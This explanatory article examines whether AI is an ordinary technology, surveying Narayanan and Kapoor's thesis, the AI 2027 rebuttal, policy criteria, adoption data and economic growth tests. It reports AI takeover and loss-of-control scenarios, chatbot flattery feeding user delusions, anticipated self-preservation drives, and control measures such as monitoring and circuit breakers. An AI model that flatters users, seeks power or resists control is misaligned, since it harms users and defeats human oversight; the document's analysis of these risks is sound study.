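# When AI stops being an ordinary technology: the proposed criteria and who should apply them

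## The distinction and why it matters for policy

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that otherwise takes human thought, such as writing, programming or reading a medical scan. One of the main disputes about AI is whether it is a normal technology, meaning a tool that people can control and whose effects will spread over decades, as electricity's did. People who reject this view expect, or already see, transformative AI, meaning AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. They doubt that courts, regulators and schools could adapt in time.

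Whether AI is still an ordinary technology affects which laws make sense. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) argues that standards, audits and liability can govern most present uses, from coding assistants to customer service, while extreme applications call for capability thresholds, staged deployment, kill-switches and international coordination. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) similarly favours conventional policy tools for a normal technology but holds out little hope for typical regulation if superintelligence spreads at unprecedented speed. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best human minds in virtually every field. Stronger measures include licences to build large models, legal limits on models' capabilities, and a halt. There is some support for a halt. According to *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026),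 more than 133,000 people, including leading AI researchers, have signed a Future of Life Institute statement calling for international action to prevent uncontrolled development of superintelligence.

Whether AI is a normal technology matters most for policies that help in one future and hurt in the other. Releasing powerful models openly, for anyone to download and alter, is a good example. If AI is normal, open release spreads defensive tools and weakens monopolies. But in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor concede that such measures might make a superintelligent system harder to control. Many other policies are worth having either way, and the essay lists several: research on AI risks, whistleblower protection, early-warning systems, and compulsory reports of harmful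 incidents. Laws against deepfakes and other present harms do not have to wait for an answer either, and a review in the legal journal Jotwell points out that the "normal technology" argument does not apply to them. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026) therefore slightly overstates the case in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* when he calls the most urgent AI policy disputes disagreements about whether AI is normal.

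### The technology in late 2026

Economists call a technology general-purpose when it finds uses across most of the economy and prompts further inventions as it spreads. Steam power, electricity and computing are the usual examples, and few people in this debate doubt that AI is another. The debate is mainly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. A handful of companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, develop them.

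Developers make such a model in two main stages. In pretraining, they feed text to a very large network of adjustable numbers. The network assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the training program then adjusts the numbers slightly to make the actual next piece more likely. After an enormous number of repetitions, the network has a broad command of language, facts and computer code. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, a grader (a person, a test program or another model) scores the attempts, and the training program makes high-scoring behaviour more common. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), traces the company's confidence in "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in written steps before they answer, to research in mid-2023.

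Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Pachocki attributes progress over spans of several years mainly to growth in training compute. An AI agent is a model with access to tools such as a web browser or a command line. It takes a step, observes the result and chooses the next step, often for a long time without a person approving each step.

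By December 2026 such systems write software, operate computers and carry out research projects. In November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Dan Williams calls perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics (*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, 2026). Pachocki believes that machine intelligence is starting to exceed that of humans "in transformative ways". The wider economy has changed much less, and in May Thompson still found that much of the evidence fitted the case for AI as a normal technology.

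### Three questions inside one

Narayanan and Kapoor separate three questions within "Is AI normal?": what AI is now (a description), where it is heading (a prediction) and how people should treat it (a prescription). People in the debate often treat an answer to one as an answer to another. For example, someone who cites ordinary employment figures is describing the present, not predicting what AI will be like in 2030 or arguing for or against licensing.

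*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, shows how much the answers can differ. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote it with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. The two groups agree that "normal technology" describes AI before "strong AGI". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most cognitive work, though definitions vary. By "strong AGI" the two groups mean systems that can do virtually everything people can do, as well as people do it, but faster and cheaper. They also agree that if companies developed and deployed such systems within the decade, the result would not be normal at all.

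*AI 2027* predicts that strong AGI will more likely than not arrive within ten years, while Narayanan and Kapoor think building it would require a long period of interaction with the real world, which laboratory work cannot speed up. Their policy recommendations for the next few years are nonetheless similar. Both sides want outside auditors to evaluate frontier systems, governments to build technical expertise, and nobody to give AI autonomous control of critical systems.

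Their shared description may already need revision. In the same text, both groups expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but the mathematical results of 2026 cast doubt on that expectation. Any description of AI should therefore include the date it was written.

The prediction also has two parts, the direction of change and its speed and scale. Williams reduces the superintelligence view to three claims: AI will soon automate most of the work of building better AI, this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human, and the world will change radically very shortly afterwards. Each claim combines both parts. He thinks the best sceptical arguments count against the speed and scale but not the direction. If he is right, institutions have more time to prepare than the superintelligence view implies, but they still need to prepare.

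A prediction about AI also does not settle what policy should be. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the writer Cal Newport (2026) denies that OpenAI and Anthropic can create superintelligence, but he still sees pursuing it as a source of harm.

### Criterion, proxy, trigger and determination

Arguments about the transition also mix up the criterion, the proxy, the trigger and the determination. Suppose parents want to know whether their sick child has a fever. The criterion is whether the child's body has raised its own temperature in response to illness. The parents can't observe this directly, so they use a thermometer reading as a proxy. The trigger is 39°C, the reading at which the family's rule requires someone to call the doctor. The determination is the diagnosis the doctor gives after examining the child.

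A proxy can mislead in either direction. A hot bath raises a healthy child's temperature reading, and paracetamol lowers a sick child's. People choose where to set a trigger. Parents have good reason to call a doctor at a lower temperature for a newborn, because delay is more dangerous at that age, even though "fever" means the same thing at any age.

For AI, one possible criterion for the transition is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better still. Scores on a set of research tasks could serve as a proxy. A legislature could set a trigger, such as a score or an amount of training compute above which a developer must submit to an outside safety review. A company, ministry or expert panel would then make the determination that a model had reached it. Triggers are useful partly because people can agree to use one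 while they still disagree about the criterion.

Makrehchi proposes five tests for a change of regime:

- whether simple scaling trends still predict how well models perform;
- whether AI systems materially improve their own training, evaluation or deployment without human oversight;
- whether audits and incident reports reliably reduce harm;
- whether computing power, energy and data still limit progress;
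- whether labour markets, education and law adapt within years, or AI overwhelms them within months.

Only the last of these criteria and rough proxies has anything like a threshold, and Makrehchi doesn't say who should apply them. The scaling test has a deeper problem, because a smooth and predictable curve is compatible with both the view that AI is an ordinary technology and the view that it isn't. *AI 2027* predicts the most abnormal future of all, and it also predicts continuous progress.

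### Missed crossing and false alarm

Whoever decides whether AI has stopped being an ordinary technology can err by treating transformative AI as ordinary (a missed crossing) or ordinary AI as transformative (a false alarm). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts helped to prepare, describes a closely related "evidence dilemma". Capabilities grow quickly but evidence about risks emerges slowly, so policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

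People who fear a loss of control believe that missing the point at which AI stops being an ordinary technology would be irreversible, and many conclude that false alarms do much less damage. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that false alarms also do lasting damage, because licences and similar restrictions would concentrate model development in a few companies, and a flaw in one widely used model would then affect everything that relies on it.

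Some simple arithmetic shows what the two sides would have to settle. Let *p* be the probability that AI is transformative, *M* the loss from a missed crossing, *F* the cost of a false alarm, and *e* the share of *M* that a precaution would actually prevent. On average the precaution is worth taking when *p·e·M* is greater than (1 − *p*)·*F*, which is the same as

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *e·M*).

If a missed crossing is ten times as bad as a false alarm, a fully effective precaution is worthwhile once *p* exceeds 1/11, or about 9 per cent. If the precaution prevents only a tenth of the loss, *p* has to exceed one half. These numbers are invented, and there are no agreed estimates of *M* or *F*. But the formula shows why a large possible catastrophe is not enough to justify a measure. Supporters of the measure also have to show that it would work.

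### The main camps

The deepest disagreements are about where AI is heading. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) sorts experts' published statements into three "doctrines": dominance, extinction and replacement.

The dominance group argues that once AI can do AI research, the leading country or company will improve its systems faster than its rivals can, and its small lead will grow until nobody can close it. The leader would use that lead to develop new weapons and cyber capabilities, until it could disable its opponents' defences with little loss to itself, a position called a decisive strategic advantage. The extinction group accepts most of the same forecast about AI progress but denies that the leader would remain in control of what it had built. The two groups therefore disagree mainly about whether operators can control a superintelligence.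 The replacement group expects AI to take over some or most human tasks while states, markets and human consumers carry on.

The "replacement" category is too broad for policy purposes. Amadori and colleagues include in it both researchers who expect slow progress and essays in which Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, foresee the automation of most jobs. A government that expects slow change is unlikely to need the same programme as one that expects most paid work to disappear. Splitting the group gives four camps.

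| Camp | Expectation | Examples | Typical policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual diffusion | AI matters greatly, but people and institutions take it up over decades | Narayanan and Kapoor; the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng | Existing regulators, resilience, help with adoption |
| Rapid replacement of human work | AI soon does most jobs; the political and economic order survives | Essays by Altman (2021) and Amodei (2024) | Basic income; taxes on capital in place of labour |
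| Decisive strategic advantage | Whoever builds superintelligence first can dominate everyone else | Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI | Stay ahead; keep the technology from rivals |
| Loss of control | Nobody can control superintelligence once it exists | Eliezer Yudkowsky; Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the risk of extinction at about half | Slow down or stop |

One person can hold parts of several of the four positions. Amadori and colleagues cite Amodei under all three of their headings. They have a stake in the debate, since two of the four co-authors work at ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence. They also collected statements without counting how many experts hold each view. Some people in the loss-of-control camp are much less tentative than Hinton. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats loss of control as the "default" outcome of superintelligence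 in the near term, with human extinction as the likely result.

Political language adds to the confusion. President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins, which sounds like a belief in decisive strategic advantage. But Sinha (2026) reports in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that he was proposing the phrase as a new name for frontier AI, so it need not refer to systems beyond human ability. Sinha rejects both panic over rogue machine minds and utopian hype as metaphors that distort law and policy.

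Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief, AI as a "controllable tool" and AI as an "uncontrollable agent". Thirty-seven per cent agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, and 51 per cent agreed that sufficiently advanced systems will develop drives towards self-preservation. The clusters are loose. Although 43 per cent thought people generally overstate catastrophic risks, 77 per cent thought technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both statements. The tool cluster knew less about AI safety research, and the most worried respondents knew slightly less about practical machine learning, which may be one reason the two groups fail to address each other's arguments. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted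 replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme, so the survey is better evidence of which beliefs go together than of how many experts belong to each cluster.

Governments can also belong to different camps. Amadori and colleagues warn that a government that expects advanced AI to give a decisive strategic advantage might take extreme measures to stop others from developing it, while one that expects only a new wave of automation would see those measures as unnecessary and provocative.

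## What it means to call AI a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean that people build AI, that firms and institutions adopt it at their own pace, and that its effects depend on what people do with it. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a normal technology can be a major one. They reject the view of AI as something like a separate species whose own development will decide the future.

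The word "normal" still misled some readers. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but it would not have shown that they disagreed with people who expect superintelligence. They added that normal technologies can have effects nobody foresees, as cars, social media and chatbots have. Chatbots' flattery, for example, seems to have fed delusions in some users.

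The thesis describes today's AI as a tool and holds that thinking of it as a humanlike mind is inaccurate and of little help in understanding its effects on society. It predicts that large economic and social effects will take decades. Narayanan and Kapoor offer this as the median outcome, attach no probabilities to it, and decline to forecast beyond a world in which AI is far more advanced than it is now. The thesis also prescribes treating AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies and building resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. Narayanan and Kapoor think political choices could still produce a very different future, even the one in *AI 2027*, so they would not accept a failed forecast on its own as proof that they had misunderstood how technology and society interact.

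Narayanan and Kapoor, who call AI a normal technology, still expect that it could eventually automate most cognitive tasks, much as the industrial revolution led machines to do most physical work. They say this in a joint text with the *AI 2027* team in Asterisk. Such a change would make AI both normal and transformative. The two groups disagree about how fast it will come and whether people will stay in control of it.

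### How a new method reaches the economy

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly argue that several slow steps separate a better AI model from a changed economy. In his slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan gives an example of each. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into products, such as an AI code editor. Early adopters start using the products, for instance to make simple apps for themselves. Finally, people, organisations and laws adapt, and software that tailors itself to each user becomes part of ordinary life. The last two steps make up diffusion.

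Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI methods have improved quickly, but they think several obstacles could slow further progress. Computing power is expensive, companies share less of their research than they did, and AI researchers tend to concentrate on popular ideas. Johan Chu and James Evans analysed more than a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas are less likely to catch on in fields that produce more papers. But Narayanan and Kapoor think their argument would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast, because they believe that benefits and risks arise mainly when people use AI.

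Turning a method into a reliable product takes longer. AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, since losing a game did no harm. Developers of self-driving cars relied on a similar loop, in which better software allowed more realistic driving, which produced better data for improving the software. This took more than two decades because they could not safely expand each round until the previous one had gone well. In other fields, much of what an organisation knows is not written down, and new knowledge about medicines or economic policy requires experiments on people, which societies will and should limit. Benchmark scores do not measure these obstacles. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth of bar exam candidates, but the exam mainly tests knowledge of the law, at which language models excel, and largely leaves out the judgement needed to prepare a case.

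In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, Scott Alexander and his colleagues point out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. They conclude that the two decades spent developing self-driving cars reflect how much data current systems need, and that future systems may need far less. This is a good answer for driving, where experience was the bottleneck, but a weaker one for drug trials, where researchers must wait for patients' bodies to respond however quickly the analyst learns.

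Adoption is slow where errors are costly, partly because buyers have learned to distrust good test results. Epic, a medical software company, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing the tool could rely on the doctor's diagnosis instead of predicting sepsis itself. Outside such fields, people's habits limit adoption. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but so infrequently that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

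Institutions adapt most slowly. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors brought little visible gain in productivity. Factory owners benefited only after they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and supervised workers. Some institutions hardly adapt at all. Narayanan and Kapoor note that air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

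To shorten the whole process much, AI would have to speed up the later steps as well as the first. Suppose the four steps take 2, 3, 5 and 20 years. If AI made the first step instantaneous, that would reduce the total only from 30 years to 28. In reality the steps overlap, because experience with products leads to better products, but the same principle applies. Alexander and colleagues expect AI to speed up the later steps too. They think a laboratory with superintelligence could use it to get round the remaining obstacles, for example by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape.

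### Capability, power and control

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely. They deny that this must end in a loss of human control, because they distinguish capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is the ability to change one's environment. People today differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate. Similarly, a model that writes flawless payment instructions has no power over a bank's money until someone connects it to the payment system.

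In the feared catastrophe, AI systems first acquire more power as they become more capable, and then act against human interests. People who expect superintelligence doubt that the first step can be prevented, so they concentrate on alignment, or training AI systems to act as people intend. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable systems from acquiring dangerous power, because they think alignment is too brittle to be the main defence.

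Narayanan and Kapoor propose tools that are mostly familiar from engineering and computer security. Operators can give a system access only to what its task requires, monitor it for unusual behaviour, make its actions reversible, and install circuit breakers that halt it when it crosses a safety limit, all without having to approve every action. Narayanan and Kapoor expect firms to want such controls because poorly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes, and they expect supervising AI and specifying its tasks to become a growing part of human work. They also think that trust has to be earned in stages. If a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible stole them instead, its owners would shut it down long before anyone gave it an important task.

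Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence that companies will show restraint comes from self-driving cars. Waymo, which was cautious, leads the industry, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and closed. But they concede that social media went differently. Researchers found it hard to trace harms to particular products, regulators acted slowly, and competition pushed companies towards more aggressive recommendation algorithms. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, although armed forces have strong reasons to give capable systems real power. And by 2026 companies were letting agents operate computers for long stretches without anyone approving each step, so the restraint their argument relies on is already under pressure.

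Alexander and colleagues accept that such controls are valuable while AI remains close to human level. Beyond that, they think the problem resembles espionage more than computer security, because an intelligence agency has to worry about the loyalty of its own staff, while the owner of a spam filter doesn't have to worry that the filter is plotting against him. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception by AI as an important but ordinary engineering problem, in which defenders have the advantage of being able to examine a system's internals. The espionage comparison gives a good reason not to rely on access controls against a very capable hostile system, but it does not show that developers will build such a system.

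The two sides also disagree about how far AI can outperform people. Narayanan and Kapoor think there are relatively few real-world tasks in which AI will outperform people by as much as it does in chess. In many others, they argue, chance limits what anyone can achieve, and skilled people are already close to the limit. Alexander and colleagues agree that there is a limit but see no reason for it to be at the human level. Forecasting, for example, has kept improving, first when the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified unusually accurate "superforecasters" and later when the forecasting site Metaculus found better ways to combine many people's predictions.

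Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the limit moves as data and tools improve, and that AI is one of the tools that make people better. This makes their claim hard to refute, because AI can hardly outperform people whose results include everything AI contributes. A fairer test is whether the person still adds anything. They admit that in chess, a person working with a machine has little better option than to defer to it. If the same became true of running a company or a research programme, the person would only nominally be in charge.

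### Objections to the comparison with earlier technologies

Some critics accept much of the forecast but object to the name. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes AI that takes over large and growing portions of human occupations as highly abnormal. It also treats some future machine minds as conscious persons with legal rights, and compares their arrival to living alongside another humanlike species for the first time since the Neanderthals died out. The objection is fair given the ordinary meaning of "normal", but changing the name would not affect whether Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast is correct.

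Other critics think the label is too kind to AI. Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk in a university series on AI in education, contrasts the term with the title of Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 bestseller, *AI Snake Oil*. The label can matter in practice because a school that regards AI as normal is more likely to ask how to use it than whether to use it.

The more serious objection is that earlier technologies did not do research or take over the new jobs they created. Thompson gives the example of cars, which changed the world but did not turn themselves into fighter jets. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) reduces the dispute to whether AI will come to cover the full range of human abilities. theahura thinks no task would remain out of reach, because a company can pay people to record themselves doing it and then train a model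 on the recordings.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that when machines take over a task, its price falls and people move to tasks that machines cannot yet do, including some that did not exist before. The set of economically valuable tasks therefore keeps changing, and AI has to keep catching up. This argument holds only while people learn the new tasks sooner than AI does, and they accept in Asterisk that strong AGI would by definition be better than people at moving to new tasks. Their reply therefore depends on the claim that nobody will build such a system soon.

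### How fast people are adopting AI

Critics also say that the adoption of chatbots already disproves the forecast of slow diffusion. Alexander and colleagues argue that the boldest users, rather than cautious institutions such as hospitals, determine how fast AI spreads. They cite studies in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, 62 per cent of programmers used AI to write code, and the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 per cent in one year. Many of these people started before their employers had decided whether to adopt AI. Embarrassing failures do not put users off for long either. In July 2025 an untested update led the chatbot Grok to call itself "MechaHitler", and after a short break millions of people went back to asking it factual questions.

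Narayanan and Kapoor reply by distinguishing deployment from diffusion. A company can offer a new capability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but diffusion depends on how many use it, for how long and for what. Almost a year after "thinking" models became available in ChatGPT, fewer than 1 per cent of users used them on any given day. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but apparently needed another year to reach 200 million. In a survey by the American Medical Association, a majority of doctors used AI, but that figure included the transcription of dictated notes. Only about 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. Estimates of AI use therefore depend heavily on what a survey counts as use.

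Narayanan and Kapoor concede that adoption feels different with AI. In the 1990s, high computer prices and slow connections gave people years to get used to the internet. New AI features now reach everyone at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use them, even if they mostly decide not to.

The evidence from 2026 supports them on ordinary businesses. In February, Exponential View (2026), citing a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, reported that 70 per cent of firms claimed to use AI but most firms were still in "shallow adoption". According to TinyFish's *Market Pulse*, a software vendor's newsletter, most firms that use AI do so in no more than three business functions, mainly to aid existing work, and some see no change in how their staff do their jobs. Both are second-hand summaries, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, they fit the undramatic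 growth and employment figures Thompson cites, and they suggest that AI use is widespread but still limited within most firms.

This evidence weakens the *AI 2027* forecast much less, because that forecast depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies matter most, because the forecast relies on their using AI to build better AI, which they could do even if hospitals took ten years to change their procedures. They face little regulation, their staff are expert users, and they can use their newest models immediately.

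Kapoor and Narayanan's 2026 reply to Thompson, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, separates two arguments that readers often conflate. The first is that AI should affect jobs gradually because it diffuses slowly. Slow diffusion offers no protection against misuse, since an attacker can do harm without first reorganising a company. For misuse, they rely on the balance between attack and defence. Automated tools have found software flaws at a superhuman scale for years, and defenders have benefited from them because they have better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan still expect a rough transition and think that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk. A reader can consistently accept their economic forecast and reject their confidence about safety, as Thompson does.

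### What the two sides agree on

The joint text came out of a workshop in July 2025. Participants spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini wrote the first draft, and Kapoor, Narayanan and three members of the *AI 2027* team revised it until it represented their views.

They call AI normal until strong AGI because of bottlenecks. As long as AI cannot learn, adapt and work independently as well as the best people, they reason, the parts of a process it cannot automate limit the whole. Workers move to other tasks, and research speeds up, though not dramatically. In a footnote, the *AI 2027* team adds that AI might stop being normal somewhat earlier, especially if it spends a long time at top human level in most jobs before it reaches that level in nearly all of them.

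Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a laboratory alone could produce strong AGI, because whether a system counts as AGI depends partly on the environment it works in. If strong AGI did arrive within the next decade, they say, their view would have failed or stopped being useful. If it came gradually over a longer period, their view might remain helpful. In November 2025 the three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years.

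Both sides expected AI to pass most existing benchmarks within a few years but still fail at some simple errands. Neither side would be very surprised if AI could not reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. They also agree that nobody has solved alignment, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous. They disagree about how to control stronger systems. *AI 2027* expects other forms of control to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, so it considers alignment indispensable.

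Part of their shared picture of the near future is already out of date. They wrote that before strong AGI, AI would mostly function as a tool and would not be able to operate autonomously for long periods, but agents in 2026 already do so. Either strong AGI is closer than Narayanan and Kapoor thought, or AI can be much more independent than the text allows and still count as normal. The year's mathematical results are less of a problem for the original essay than for the joint text, because Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that experiments on people would slow scientific discovery, and a mathematical proof needs no experiments.

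### What would prove the thesis wrong

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their guide that the thesis can seem "almost tautological". They restate its core as the claim that better AI affects society through a long causal chain, which gives people many chances to intervene. In their view, anyone who shares this understanding already subscribes to the thesis. They also say that a breakthrough tomorrow should not make anyone more sceptical of it, and that the disappointing release of GPT-5 in 2025 was no evidence for it.

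If no breakthrough can count against the thesis, impressive new models cannot settle the argument, and critics need other evidence. The claim that technologies change society only through use is close to a truism, but the claim that this process will take decades is a real forecast, as are several predictions in the original essay.

| Prediction | What would count against it | Value as a test |
|---|---|---|
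| Adoption stays slow where errors are costly | Hospitals, courts or banks soon let new AI systems make important decisions unchecked | Good |
| AI does not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events | Repeated, clear wins over expert teams | Good, once someone defines "meaningfully" |
| AI does not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests | Success in studies where subjects have much to lose | Poor, since such studies are hard to run ethically |
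| A growing share of human work consists of controlling AI | Firms remove human supervisors and do better without them | Weak, since almost any work with AI can count as control |
| AI's role in AI research grows gradually | A sudden jump | Weak, since *AI 2027* also predicts continuous growth |

The prediction about forecasting would still hold if AI tied with a team of professionals or beat individual amateurs. Studies of persuasion have involved sacrifices too small to be informative. In one, participants who gave in to the AI lost a £20 bonus, but the money went to charity, and people often give to charity without being manipulated.

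Adoption in high-stakes work is the most useful of the five. Narayanan and Kapoor call the adoption rate of new applications a key metric, and in April 2025 they had seen no example of rapid adoption in consequential tasks, even where regulation was not a barrier. The business surveys of 2026 are consistent with this, but they mix trivial uses with important ones, so they are weak evidence about hospitals, courts or banks.

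The thesis will be hardest to defend once AI can do a job well and only human barriers remain. Narayanan and Kapoor planned to develop their benchmarking project, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, into an early-warning system that would show when agents had become capable enough to transform particular fields. They regard that level of capability as necessary but not always sufficient for large effects, and accept that reaching it will put their claims about non-technical barriers under much greater strain. If those barriers are as strong as they think, very capable systems and modest economic effects should coexist for many years. The two did coexist in 2026, but *AI 2027* would also lead one to expect a year like that just before strong AGI.

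Both authors have continued to defend the thesis in 2026. Narayanan (2026) said in *What will be left for us to work on?*, his July keynote to the International Conference on Machine Learning, that the framework is correct and useful "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, for example through recursive self-improvement. He urged his audience to take that possibility seriously, but denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In October he defended the thesis again on The Ezra Klein Show, in *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), whose title restates the distinction between capability and power.

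In the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor extended the thesis to AI that improves its own capabilities, arguing that a better technical design cannot remove obstacles in the outside world. They thought the field was nowhere near recursive self-improvement, and admitted in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if it happened. The keynote now makes that condition part of the main claim. The *AI 2027* team could largely accept this qualified claim, since they too expect AI to be normal until it takes over AI research or comes close to strong AGI. The two groups still disagree about how soon that will happen, and whether obstacles outside the laboratory would hold it back.

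## Economic and social change as the test

One way to decide whether AI has stopped being an ordinary technology is to look at how it has changed the economy and society. This test doesn't require settling whether a machine understands what it writes or thinks as a person does.

The usual definition of transformative AI, by a change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, comes from the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, thought it left a great deal to judgement, so he added a longer definition. AI qualifies under the longer one if any of these is true:

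- it could do, without human help, everything scientists do in developing a technology that then drives such a change;
- it could do, for roughly what human staff cost, the work that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages;
- it is itself the main driver of such a change, for example as a surveillance system or an autonomous weapon.

The first two conditions describe what AI can do, not what it has changed. An AI system able to do half the world's paid work would meet the longer definition as soon as its developers finished it, even if the law barred all employers from using it for years. Karnofsky acknowledged that neither definition strictly implies the other. Open Philanthropy later reported that most people who came across the short definition misunderstood it, possibly because it sounds like the common talk of a "4th industrial revolution".

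### Electricity, nuclear weapons and the internet

Karnofsky's comparison sets a very high level of change as the test. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, add two lower levels. At every level they require practically irreversible change, meaning change that no group could undo even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. The levels differ in how many parts of life change (breadth) and how much they change (extremity).

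Narrowly transformative AI would irreversibly change one domain, such as warfare or education. Nuclear weapons are the historical parallel, because they permanently changed how great powers think about war but had little effect on the rest of the economy. Transformative AI, the middle grade in Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's scheme, would change most important aspects of life, as electricity did. The internet also belongs in this grade, since they list it as a general-purpose technology. Radically transformative AI would shift the basic measures of human progress and well-being, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. No single technology has clearly done that. Steam power is a candidate, but scholars disagree about how much of the industrial revolution it caused.

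Only the top grade matches Karnofsky's definition. Electricity is "transformative" on this scale but "normal" in Narayanan and Kapoor's vocabulary. When two experts disagree about whether AI is transformative, officials should first ask both how they would classify electricity.

Irreversibility alone does not separate important technologies from trivial ones. The QWERTY keyboard dates from the 1870s and is unlikely to change, as Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone point out, but it did not transform civilisation. Their definitions also refer to AI's *potential* effects, because nobody can be certain of the effects in advance. This makes the scale more useful for planning, but anyone who applies it has to forecast those effects.

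### A tenfold rise in growth

The top grade can also be defined by a number. World output grows by about 3 per cent a year, and on one version of the criterion AI is transformative if it raises that rate tenfold, to about 30 per cent. An economy growing at 3 per cent doubles in about 23 years. At 30 per cent it doubles in about 2.6 years, less than the three years a parliament might take to pass a law. After a decade, the economy would be a third larger at the lower rate and almost fourteen times its original size at the higher one.

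No technology of the past 150 years would have passed this test. US income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1870, while electrification, cars, antibiotics and the internet spread. In *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (Conversable Economist, 2026), the economist Timothy Taylor suggests that the US may have needed all these inventions just to keep growing at 2 per cent. AI could therefore matter as much as electricity without raising the growth rate.

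### Nordhaus's tests

Growth of 30 per cent would be obvious once it came. The economist William Nordhaus looked for earlier signs in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity* (2015). He uses "Singularity" for the point at which progress in computing makes growth accelerate sharply, and sets the threshold at 20 per cent a year.

Cheap computing does not transform the economy by itself, because most production also requires labour, energy and materials. Its effect depends on how readily firms and consumers replace other things with information as it gets cheaper, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. Suppose the price of information falls by 10 per cent relative to wages. If firms respond by increasing their use of information relative to labour by more than about 10 per cent, the elasticity is above one, and information takes a growing share of their spending. If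 they respond by less, the elasticity is below one, the share shrinks, and further progress in computing matters less and less to the economy.

Nordhaus simulated an economy with an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of 1.25, a fixed workforce, and capital that becomes 10 per cent more productive every year. Growth became extremely rapid after about 70 years. Almost all income went to the owners of capital, but wages still soared because the economy was so large that even a tiny share of it was a large sum.

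Nordhaus then looked for the same pattern in US data, and five of his seven tests were negative. In July 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updated three of the tests, using the list of six in the version of his paper published in 2021.

| Expected as a Singularity approaches | Nordhaus, 2015 | Stanford Digital Economy Lab, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers spend a growing share on the products of fast-improving industries | No | Not tracked |
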